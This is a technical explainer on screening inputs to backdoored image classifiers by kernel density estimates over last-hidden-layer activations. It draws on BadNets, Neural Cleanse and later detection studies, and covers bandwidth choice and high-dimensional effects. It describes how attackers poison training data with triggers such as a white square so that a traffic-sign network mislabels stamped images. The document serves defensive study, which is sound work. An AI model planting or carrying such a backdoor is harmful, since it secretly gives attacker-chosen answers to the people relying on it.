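# Detecting Backdoored Inputs from Hidden-Layer Activations with Kernel Density Estimates

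## Backdoored classifiers and what their hidden layers show

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into a neural network. The network behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the attacker's answer when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Much of the research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker's answer is then usually one particular class, called the target class. A trojaned input is an input to a backdoored model that contains the trigger.

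The owner of a suspect network can search its training data for tampering, test the trained network for a backdoor, or retrain it to try to remove one. The owner can also leave the network unchanged and check each input as it arrives. Some detectors do this by comparing the activations that the network computes just before its decision with those that clean inputs produce. One way to compare them is kernel density estimation, which scores an input by how densely the activations of clean examples cluster around its own.

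### How a backdoor gets into a traffic-sign classifier

Training a large network is expensive, so many users hire a cloud service to do it or download a network trained by someone else. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies and labels them as the target class. These copies, called poisoned training samples, are added to the original training set. Ordinary training on the enlarged set finds weights that fit both the clean and the stamped images, so the attacker doesn't need to edit any weights by hand.

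Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, did this to a classifier for GTSRB, a German collection of 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. Their trigger was a white square, four pixels by four, in the bottom right corner. Across their experiments they poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data, or roughly 3,500 to 7,000 of GTSRB's 35,288 training images. They picked the target class at random. It was class 33, according to Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), who later tested a detector on the same network in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*. A poisoned image might be a stop sign with the white square in its corner and the label of class 33. After training, the network assigned 97.40% of the test images with the square to the target class.

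The backdoored network scored 96.51% on clean test images, while a network trained with the same configuration on only clean data scored 96.83%. The gap is about 40 of some 12,600 images, and a buyer would normally have no clean network to compare against. A larger clean test set would not help much either, because none of its images would have the white square in the corner that triggers the backdoor.

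Gu and colleagues describe a buyer who accepts a network if its accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed figure. The attacker must therefore reach that figure while also making the trigger work, and these aims barely conflict. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. Accuracy fell more in their experiments on American traffic signs, with a sticker of a bomb as the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs dropped from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner would have noticed this drop by comparing the network with an honest one, but otherwise would probably have assumed that speed-limit signs are hard to classify.

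*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes attacks by the same two numbers, clean accuracy and attack success rate (the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class). *FIGhost* (2025) describes an attack that uses fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp on physical traffic signs. The backdoor reduced the sign detectors' average precision on clean images by only 0.14%.

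Trojaned inputs resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with small perturbations that cause a network without a backdoor to misclassify them. To make adversarial examples, an attacker computes a new perturbation for each input without changing the network. A backdoor attack requires an altered network and, in its simplest form, uses the same trigger on every input. The resemblance matters because researchers developed several of the detectors for adversarial examples before trying them on trojaned inputs.

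### The last hidden layer and the logits

A classifier passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The outputs of the neurons in a layer are its activations. Write $\phi(x)$ for the activations of the last hidden layer when the input is $x$. The rest of the network is short:

$$z = W\phi(x) + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ make up the final linear layer, whose outputs $z$, one per class, are the logits. The second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. So the classifier consists of a feature extractor $\phi$, which does nearly all the computation, and a linear rule that weights the features.

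Writers use the names inconsistently. "Final-layer outputs" can mean $\phi(x)$ or $z$, and $\phi(x)$ is also called the "penultimate layer", the "second to last layer" and, in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the "representation layer". Fu and colleagues split the network earlier, with the convolutional layers, for example, as the feature extractor and everything after them as the decision function.

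Confusing the hidden-layer activations $\phi(x)$ with the logits $z$ is the mistake that does harm. The digit classifier of Gu and colleagues has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer and 10 logits, so there are at least 502 independent directions in which $\phi(x)$ can move without changing any logit. Two images can therefore have identical logits, and identical probabilities, while their activation vectors lie far apart. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a trigger's effect on the logits as mainly an abnormal rise in the target-class logit. But a sharp, well-lit photograph of a genuine target-class sign also produces a high logit for that class. The last hidden layer is a better place to look for a difference between the two, if there is one.

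### Same label, different reasons

The case for looking for backdoors in hidden-layer activations goes back to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). Suppose an attacker has trained a network to classify stop signs with a Post-it note as speed-limit signs. When the network is given a genuine speed-limit sign, it responds to the features it has learned for speed limits. When it is given a stop sign with the note, it responds to the features of a stop sign and to the note, and the note determines the label. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to be visible in the activations, even though both images get the same label.

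The separation hypothesis is that $\phi(x)$ has a different distribution over clean inputs of the target class than over trojaned inputs that the model puts in that class. Every detector that compares activation vectors with clean ones depends on some version of this hypothesis.

Chen and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, American traffic signs and film reviews. The trigger in the reviews was a made-up signature at the end of the text. They projected the activations of the last hidden layer onto the three directions in which they vary most. Clean and poisoned samples formed two distinct clusters in each poisoned class they plotted. The positive reviews, which they had not targeted, did not split this way.

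Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the same layer by how much their activations differed between clean images and images with the trigger, and kept the top 1%. In the GTSRB network, these neurons had an average activation of 42.86 on clean images and 304.05 on images with the white square. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected the neurons for it and drew the clean images at random rather than from the target class. More persuasively, the attack still worked when they set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, so the top 1% were enough to carry the backdoor.

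Yet training does not guarantee separation. It rewards the network for giving poisoned samples the target label, whether or not their activation vectors lie apart from the clean ones. The 2021 overview reports that subtle triggers separate poorly, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *FLARE* (2024) found no layer at which clean and poisoned samples separated consistently across attacks. For a patch attack in which each class has its own target, the two groups were separate in shallow and middle layers but moved closer together in deeper ones. For WaNet, an attack that uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger, they barely separated in most layers. These observations come from two-dimensional plots, where overlap does not prove overlap in the full space, but they are enough to treat the hypothesis as an empirical regularity with known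 exceptions. Triggers that work on only one class, or that differ from image to image, weaken the hypothesis further.

### Cleaning a training set and screening inputs

Defenders use the separation hypothesis for two different jobs, and papers on one are easily mistaken for papers on the other.

Cleaning a training set means picking out the poisoned samples from the clean ones. The defender must have the training data, including its labels, and be able to run a network trained on it and read the network's activations. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can corrupt samples and labels but takes no part in the training itself. Their method's main advantage is that it needs no data known to be clean. This is possible because the poisoned samples are all present at once and can form their own cluster.

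Screening means deciding, for each input to a deployed model, whether to trust the answer. The defender has usually obtained the model from someone else and has never seen the training data. To screen inputs, the defender needs access to the model's internals, to compute $\phi(x)$, and a reference set of samples that can be assumed to be clean. Fu and colleagues, for instance, gave the defender of the GTSRB network 4,996 clean validation images. Their attacker controlled all of the training but never saw those images. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, likewise assume that the defender can read the model's parameters and intermediate values and has enough clean samples.

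A screener has only one input to examine, which may be the first trojaned input the model has received, so it cannot look for a cluster. The screener also does not know the target class, but if the backdoor has worked, it is the class the model predicts. The screener therefore compares $\phi(x)$ with the reference samples of the predicted class. This relies heavily on a clean reference set, because if a few trojaned samples get into it, later ones will lie close to them and look normal.

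Whether to clean the training data or screen inputs at prediction time depends on how the attacker implanted the backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters the weights of a finished model may leave no trace in the training data, in which case cleaning it doesn't help. Screening might still catch the attack, though it delays every prediction slightly and raises some false alarms. If the attacker poisoned the training data, cleaning removes the problem at its source, but this is not yet a solved problem. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), which proposes training only on a selected part of the data, found that earlier defences lost up to 7% in accuracy on GTSRB and let at least one attack implant its backdoor.

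### Measuring errors and distances

A screening detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of trojaned inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Both rates measure the detector's performance, whereas clean accuracy and attack success rate measure the model's behavior. Some papers report the complements instead, so a false negative rate of 4% means a true positive rate of 96%.

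A detector might rank ten inputs, four trojaned (T) and six clean (C), from most to least suspicious as T, T, C, T, C, C, T, C, C, C. The two rates depend on how far down the list the threshold is set.

| Inputs flagged | Trojaned inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| Top 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
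| Top 7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random trojaned input ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a trojaned and a clean input. The first two trojaned inputs outrank all six clean ones, the third outranks five and the last outranks three, so 20 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

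A detector with a high AUC can still be useless when trojaned inputs are rare. If one input in 100,000 is trojaned, a false positive rate of 1% means about a thousand false alarms for every trojaned input. Performance at much lower false positive rates then matters most, but this far-left part of the ROC curve contributes very little to the area under it.

The score itself needs some notion of distance from the clean samples. Plain Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although a class may vary a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If the clean activation vectors of class $c$ have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, it is

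$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)}$$

For a single neuron, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

An estimate of $\Sigma_c$ from $n$ samples has rank at most $n-1$, so inverting it for a layer of 512 neurons takes at least 513 clean samples of the class. The 4,996 validation images of Fu and colleagues average 116 per class. With so few, a defender has to pool the classes, regularise the estimate or reduce the number of dimensions first. The distance also treats each class as one cluster around its mean. If clean photographs of a sign form two clusters, say one for day and one for night, an input halfway between them gets a distance near zero even though no clean sample is near it. A kernel density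 estimate avoids this error because it measures closeness to individual samples.

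## Scoring an input by kernel density in the last hidden layer

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every reference point and averages the bumps. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, applied this idea to the last hidden layer of image classifiers to catch adversarial examples. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) tested adversarial-example detectors on backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces.

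Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements look like photographs. Feinman and colleagues assumed, as many researchers do, that these lie on or near a thin curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all images. Each class has its own part of the surface, called a submanifold. A perturbation that changes the network's answer without changing what the picture shows should push the image off the surface. They measured this in the last hidden layer instead of in pixels because they expected the deeper layers to straighten the surface, making it easier to model.

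### The algorithm and two traps in the formula

The detector handles an input $x$ in four steps.

1. Run $x$ through the network and record the predicted class $t$ and the activation vector $\phi(x)$.
2. Look up the stored activation vectors $\phi(x_1), \dots, \phi(x_n)$ of the $n$ training points of class $t$.
3. Compute the density score:

$$\hat f_t(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

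4. Flag $x$ if the score is below a threshold.

A training point with the same activation vector as the input contributes 1 to the sum. A point at a distance of $\sigma$, the bandwidth, contributes 0.37, one at $2\sigma$ contributes 0.018, and one at $3\sigma$ contributes 0.0001. So $\sigma$ sets how far each point's influence reaches. The threshold can come from the scores of clean inputs. For example, *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) sets the threshold of its own detector to give a tolerable false positive rate, such as 1%, on clean data.

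The training points are a safe reference set for detecting adversarial examples, because the attacker doesn't alter the training data. A backdoor attacker can poison that data, so the defender needs clean samples from another source and usually has far fewer of them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, whereas Fu and colleagues had an average of 116 validation images per traffic-sign class.

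The printed formula can mislead anyone who reuses it. Feinman and colleagues divide by $n$ when they introduce kernel density estimation in general, but not in the score they define for the last hidden layer. That score is a sum, so it grows with the size of the class. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, where all classes are about the same size. On a dataset with unequal classes, a class with 2,000 reference points gives scores ten times as high as a class with 200, even if the points are equally dense around the input. A single threshold would then raise too many false alarms in small classes and miss trojaned inputs in large ones.

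The denominator is also easy to get wrong. The usual Gaussian divides the squared distance by $2\sigma^2$, while the printed formula divides it by $\sigma^2$. The code that Feinman and colleagues released, *detecting adversarial samples*, uses the density estimator from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, which divides by $2\sigma^2$ and also averages over the points. The code's bandwidth of 1.20 for handwritten digits therefore corresponds to 1.20 × √2, or about 1.70, in the printed formula. Using 1.20 in the printed formula squares each point's contribution, so 0.01 becomes 0.0001.

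### Where an adversarial example can lie

Feinman and colleagues distinguish three positions for an adversarial example that has left the surface of natural images. In one, the example has crossed the decision boundary into empty space, far from the clean samples of the predicted class. Its density score is then low, and the detector catches it easily.

The input may instead lie close to those clean samples and close to the boundary with its true class. Density is a weak signal here, but the network's answer is unstable, which a measure of uncertainty can reveal. The hardest inputs to detect lie close to the clean samples and far from the boundary, a case Feinman and colleagues draw as a pocket in the submanifold. Density and uncertainty both provide little signal there.

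Their measure of uncertainty uses dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. They left dropout on at prediction time, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied.

They tested both measures on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Their simplest attack, FGSM, computes which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, then takes one step in that direction. BIM takes many small steps of the same kind. They ran one version that stopped as soon as the label changed (BIM-A) and another that continued well past that point (BIM-B). JSMA changes the pixels that most influence the network's answer, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner uses numerical optimisation to find a small perturbation that changes the label.

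Feinman and colleagues tracked the density score of a few digits through successive steps of BIM. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. The images were moving towards the wrong class, but most did not reach the region where that class's clean samples lie. The researchers also compared each finished adversarial example with its original image, scoring each under its own predicted class. The adversarial example had the lower density in 90.5% to 98.5% of cases on MNIST, depending on the attack, and in 70.1% (FGSM) to 98.8% (BIM-B) of cases on CIFAR-10. An uninformative score would give 50%. A screener's task is harder than these comparisons because the screener doesn't have the original image.

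### Density alone and density with dropout

The AUCs that people quote from the 2017 paper (0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN) are for a logistic regression that combines density with dropout uncertainty. This combined detector did better than either measure alone. The paper includes ROC curves for density alone but no AUC values.

The regression also needs labelled examples of the attack, which Feinman and colleagues generated with the four attacks they tested against. A defender who does not know the trigger has no such examples, but can still use the density score, which needs only clean samples. This difference may explain why Raghuram and colleagues list the method among both supervised and unsupervised detectors.

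Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, supplied the missing numbers by building on the framework of Feinman and colleagues and measuring density alone, dropout alone and the two together. As in the 2017 experiments, the negative examples were equal numbers of clean images and images with harmless random noise.

| Dataset and detector | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Optimised |
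|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, density alone | 0.781 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.952 |
| MNIST, density and dropout | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10, density alone | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10, density and dropout | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| SVHN, density alone | 0.704 | 0.772 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| SVHN, density and dropout | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.907 |

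Density alone is nearly perfect against BIM-B and poor against FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it is also poor against BIM-A, which stops right at the decision boundary, and the improvement there comes entirely from dropout, which scored 0.816 alone. Against BIM-B on MNIST, density works and dropout fails. Dropout alone scored 0.255, well below chance, because the network's predictions were more stable on these images than on clean ones.

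An attack that goes deep into the wrong class is the easiest for density to catch, possibly because the extra steps push the activations past the clean samples. Trojaned inputs could overshoot in the same way. In the traffic-sign network of Wang and colleagues, the neurons most affected by the white square averaged about seven times their clean value. Trojaned inputs may also resemble BIM-B more than BIM-A because the attacker trains the network to answer confidently when the trigger is present. If so, density would be the more useful of the two measures.

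These numbers call for some caution because Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival measure, which beat density in every column, although they gave density a fair chance by tuning its bandwidth on detection performance. The two teams also reported different results for the same combined detector. Against BIM-B on MNIST, Feinman and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.821 and Ma and colleagues 0.988. Against FGSM on the same dataset, Feinman and colleagues reported the higher AUC, 0.906 compared with 0.824. The networks and bandwidths differed, and such differences can evidently change an AUC by more than 0.1.

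### Choosing the bandwidth

To see what the bandwidth does, suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons and the clean samples of a class have the activation vectors (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). One new input has the activation vector (0.5,0.5), in the middle of the clean samples, and another has (3,0), well outside them.

With $\sigma = 1$, the squared distance from the middle point to every clean sample is 0.5, so its score is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.607. The squared distances from (3,0) are 9, 4, 10 and 5, so its score, the average of the four kernel terms, is 0.006. Any threshold between the two scores separates the two inputs.

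| Bandwidth σ | Score at (0.5,0.5) | Score at (3,0) | Average held-out log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ | −96.9 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.006 | −2.4 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.933 | −5.8 |

With $\sigma = 0.1$ both scores are practically zero. The bumps are so narrow that the estimate is a set of isolated spikes, and the middle of the class lies in a gap between them. A point at (1.2,0), just outside the square, scores 0.005, far higher than the middle. With $\sigma = 1$ the middle scores higher, as it should.

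With $\sigma = 10$ the two scores are close together. A threshold of 0.95 would still separate them, but the estimate no longer reflects the shape of the class. When $\sigma$ is much larger than all the distances, $\exp(-r^2/\sigma^2)$ is nearly $1 - r^2/\sigma^2$, so the score depends only on the average squared distance to the clean samples. Ranking inputs by that average is the same as ranking them by Euclidean distance from the class mean, which fails on a class with two clusters.

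Held-out likelihood offers a way to choose $\sigma$ without any attack data. The defender sets some clean samples aside, builds the density estimate from the rest, and measures how high a density the estimate gives to the samples set aside. The best $\sigma$ maximises

$$L(\sigma) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v} \log\!\left[\frac{1}{(\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\,\hat f_t(v)\right]$$

where $v$ runs over the $m$ held-out samples, $t$ is the class of $v$, and $d$ is the number of neurons. The factor in front of $\hat f_t$ makes the total volume under the estimate equal to 1. The detector can do without it, because it is the same for every input, but the choice of bandwidth cannot. Without it, widening the bumps would always raise the scores and the best $\sigma$ would be infinite.

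In the four-point example, each clean sample can be held out in turn, and its squared distances to the other three are always 1, 1 and 2. The last column of the table gives the resulting averages, and the one for $\sigma = 1$ is clearly the highest. A finer search finds the maximum near $\sigma = 1.08$.

The samples used to choose the bandwidth must be held out. Feinman and colleagues write that one may choose the bandwidth that maximises the log-likelihood of the training data. Taken literally, with each point counted among its own neighbours, this fails. Every point is at distance zero from itself, so shrinking $\sigma$ increases its contribution to its own density estimate without limit, and the best bandwidth is zero. In their code they note that they chose the bandwidths by cross-validation, which avoids the problem by holding out each part of the data in turn, but they do not name the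 quantity they maximised.

Maximizing likelihood selects the bandwidth that best describes clean data, which may not be the one that best separates attacks. Ma and colleagues instead searched for the bandwidth with the highest AUC, averaged over the five attacks. They found 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, the same values as in the released code, and 3.79 for MNIST, where the code has 1.20. They also found that the density detector's AUC varied considerably with the bandwidth. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't tune the bandwidth this way, so held-out likelihood remains the natural default, though it probably loses some performance.

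### What changes with hundreds of neurons

The last hidden layers in the released code have 128 neurons for MNIST and SVHN and 512 for CIFAR-10. In so many dimensions, the few stored activations closest to the input's activation largely determine the average in the density score.

If two reference points are at squared distances of 100 and 110 from the input and $\sigma = 1$, they contribute $e^{-100}$ and $e^{-110}$. The nearer point therefore counts $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much, even though the other is only 5% farther away, at a distance of 10.5 instead of 10. Matching the nearer point's contribution would take about 22,000 points at the greater distance, and few classes have that many.

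The same holds for a whole reference set. A sum of $n$ positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times as large. If $r_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest reference point, then

$$-\frac{r_{\min}^2}{\sigma^2} - \log n \;\le\; \log \hat f_t(x) \;\le\; -\frac{r_{\min}^2}{\sigma^2}$$

With 5,000 reference points, $\log n$ is about 8.5. When the values of $r_{\min}^2/\sigma^2$ for different inputs differ by much more than 8.5, the distance from each input to its nearest reference point alone determines which input looks more suspicious. The detector is then in effect a nearest-neighbour detector, and reducing $\sigma$ further hardly changes the ranking.

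This tends to happen in large layers because a squared distance sums one term per neuron. If the neurons vary independently, the typical squared distance grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while its spread across reference points grows with the square root of that number. The spread therefore shrinks as a percentage of the typical squared distance, but the relative contributions of two points depend on the absolute difference between their squared distances, which tends to grow. A wide enough bandwidth removes the effect. With $\sigma = 10$, the two points above contribute similar amounts, 0.37 and 0.33.

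But a good density estimate usually needs a narrower bandwidth. In *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, Biroli and Mézard (2024) analysed kernel density estimates as the number of dimensions $d$ and the number of points $n$ grow together, with the ratio $\log n / d$ held fixed. Below a critical bandwidth, a few points dominate the sum, and the log density depends mainly on the distance to the nearest one. For standard Gaussian data with a ratio of 0.1, the critical bandwidth is about 1.37 standard deviations, if the kernel divides squared distance by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth.

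They illustrated this with 164 points in 51 dimensions. With a bandwidth of 3, the log of the estimate at a fixed location stayed close to its expected level from one random dataset to the next. With a bandwidth of 0.9, near the optimum for mean squared error, rare datasets with a point very close to that location dominated the average, and a typical dataset gave a much lower value.

Biroli and Mézard also studied the bandwidth that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the estimate is from the true distribution. In the cases they analysed, this bandwidth lies below the critical value. Minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the expected log density of fresh clean samples, the quantity estimated by held-out likelihood. A defender who tunes the bandwidth carefully on clean data should therefore expect to get something close to a nearest-neighbour detector.

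More clean data would not change this much. According to the classical formula that Biroli and Mézard quote, the best bandwidth for $n$ reference points in $d$ dimensions shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. With 512 neurons, going from 116 to 5,000 reference points would reduce it by less than 1%. Feinman and colleagues' remark that a larger training set permits a smaller bandwidth without spikes is true in one or two dimensions.

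Activation vectors are not standard Gaussian data, and many neurons in a layer rise and fall together, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of neurons. The degree to which the nearest point dominates should therefore be measured. If $w_i$ is the share of the sum that reference point $i$ contributes, then $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ is the effective number of points in the average. It equals $n$ when all points contribute equally and 1 when one point contributes everything. For the two points at squared distances of 100 and 110, it is 1.0001.

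Raghuram and colleagues consider density models poorly suited to a network's internal representations because these often have very many dimensions. This objection is stronger for early layers than for the last hidden layer. In the released code's CIFAR-10 network, the first layer outputs 32,768 numbers per image and the last hidden layer outputs 512.

A defender can also drop the bandwidth and score an input by its nearest-neighbour distance. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a detector of this kind for inputs unlike the training data. It scales every activation vector to length 1, finds the distance from each reference vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and sorts these distances in ascending order to set the threshold. With 5,000 reference vectors and a tolerated error of 1%, the threshold is the 4,950th distance. The detector flags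 any input whose distance to its $k$-th nearest reference vector exceeds this threshold.

Because the detector depends on the nearest point, it is sensitive to odd samples in the reference set. If one clean photograph lies far from the rest of its class, any input that lands beside it gets a high score. Using the fifth or tenth neighbour instead of the first reduces this risk. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to move extreme vectors in the reference set closer to the centre, where most of the others lie.

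### Logarithms, scaling and cost

The score at (3,0) with $\sigma = 0.1$ was 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵. In single precision, which neural networks commonly use, anything below about $e^{-104}$ is rounded to zero. In double precision, the limit is about $e^{-745}$. With the bandwidth of 0.26 that the code uses for CIFAR-10, a score becomes zero even in double precision once the nearest squared distance exceeds about 100. No threshold can separate inputs that all score zero.

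The remedy is to work with logarithms throughout. Let $a_i = \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ and let $a_{\min}$ be the smallest of these values. Then

$$\log \hat f_t(x) = -a_{\min} + \log\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,a_{\min}-a_i}\right]$$

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum can't round to zero. For the two points at squared distances of 100 and 110, the logarithm is −100 + log(0.50002), or −100.69. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores, and Feinman and colleagues likewise set their threshold on the logarithm.

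The density score uses the same bandwidth in every direction, so it has the same weakness as plain Euclidean distance. If the trigger acts mainly through neurons that vary little, noise in the other neurons can hide its effect. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation over the clean samples corrects this.

Some neurons may be inactive on every clean sample, which makes their standard deviation zero. Discarding them would be a mistake, because activity in a neuron that responds only to the trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor. Adding a small constant to each standard deviation keeps these neurons in the score, but if the constant is too small, slight activity in one of them can cause a false alarm.

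Scaling each vector to length 1, as the nearest-neighbour detector does, removes the overall size of the activations and keeps only their proportions. A trigger that multiplied every activation by the same factor would therefore be undetectable after scaling, although one that raised the activations of only a few neurons would still be visible.

The right bandwidth also depends on the scale of the activations, so if all activations double, $\sigma$ must double too. Ma and colleagues found bandwidths ranging from 0.26 to 3.79 for three small networks, a factor of almost 15. The released code prints a warning to tune the bandwidth again for any new model.

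Scoring an input takes little computation at this size. The network already computes $\phi(x)$ to make its prediction, so the extra work is calculating $n$ distances in $d$ dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 class, that is 5,000 × 512, or about 2.6 million multiplications. The network in the released code needs roughly 41 million to classify the image, so the check adds about 6%. Storing the activation vectors of all 50,000 training images in single precision takes about 100 megabytes. Dropout uncertainty needs no stored vectors, but it requires 50 more runs of the network for every input.

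## Kernel density tested on trojaned inputs

If trojaned inputs overshoot the clean samples of the target class, as adversarial examples made with BIM-B may do, the density score should catch them easily. Jin and colleagues tested this in 2020 by running four adversarial-example detectors on backdoored image classifiers. The journal version, *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, appeared online in 2022 with the main results unchanged and three more attacks added.

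### The backdoored networks and the defender's data

The backdoors came from the BadNets method, which trains a network on extra images with a trigger and a false label. For handwritten digits, Jin and colleagues stamped a white square, four pixels by four, on 6,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and labelled them as the digit 1. For traffic signs, they reused the GTSRB network of Wang and colleagues, whose trigger is also a white square. For faces, they used PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, and made two backdoored versions of VGG-16, a 16-layer network. One version had a small coloured square as its trigger, and the other had a watermark spread over the whole photograph. Both classify trojaned inputs as class 0.

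| Network and trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Clean accuracy without | Bandwidth σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 100% | 99.11% | 98.98% | 1.2 |
| GTSRB, white square | 97.44% | 96.51% | 97.79% | 0.1 |
| PubFig, coloured square | 100% | 95.27% | 95.56% | 0.5 |
| PubFig, watermark | 99.89% | 94.76% | 95.56% | 0.5 |

The defender has 1,000 clean samples, an average of 100 per digit, 23 per traffic sign and 12 per celebrity. The density score formula refers to training samples of the predicted class, so the density estimates may have used a larger pool than these 1,000 samples.

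Jin and colleagues write that they found the best bandwidths "through evaluations", but they don't say what quantity they optimised. If they chose the values that best separated trojaned inputs from clean ones, they used information that a real defender lacks, and the results are a best case. Their bandwidth for MNIST, 1.2, matches the value in the code that Feinman and colleagues released.

### Nearly perfect on square triggers

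The adversarial examples in the comparison came from the attack by Carlini and Wagner. The AUCs of the density score were:

| Network and trigger | Adversarial examples | Trojaned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 0.8549 | 0.9999 |
| GTSRB, white square | 0.7952 | 0.9925 |
| PubFig, coloured square | 0.8075 | 0.9964 |
| PubFig, watermark | 0.7795 | 0.7085 |

The score misranked fewer than one pair in 100 with a square trigger, but roughly 15 to 20 pairs in 100 with adversarial examples on the same three rows.

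Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two attacks work. An attacker making an adversarial example looks for the smallest change that moves one image across the decision boundary, so the altered image lies just past the boundary. A trigger is the same for every image and has to work even on those that start far from the boundary, so it moves most images well past it.

Another of their detectors, model mutation, supports the claim about the boundary. It makes 100 copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy's last layers, and counts how many copies change the input's label. With a little noise, adversarial examples often changed label, while clean images and trojaned inputs mostly kept theirs. With more noise, most clean images changed label too, but trojaned inputs did not. Trojaned inputs also keep their label when the image is blurred or has noise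 added to it, because the trigger survives, so detectors that look for a label change after these edits miss them. At high dropout rates, trojaned inputs were more stable than clean ones in the traffic-sign and face networks, but the two were indistinguishable on MNIST.

However, an input can be deep inside the target class's region, far from the boundary, and still lie among that class's clean samples, where density estimates cannot distinguish it from them. The argument therefore holds only if the trigger pushes inputs past the clean samples or off to one side.

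The journal version includes a test of this assumption, although it does not present it as one. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images, without any backdoor training. If sharing one pattern were enough to separate inputs from clean data, density estimation should detect these images about as well as trojaned ones. It did fairly well on MNIST (0.9474) and PubFig (0.9293). On GTSRB it scored 0.6610, worse than against ordinary adversarial examples and far below the 0.9925 for trojaned inputs. So at least on GTSRB, backdoor training must account for much of the separation. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a few neurons in the same network respond strongly to the white square.

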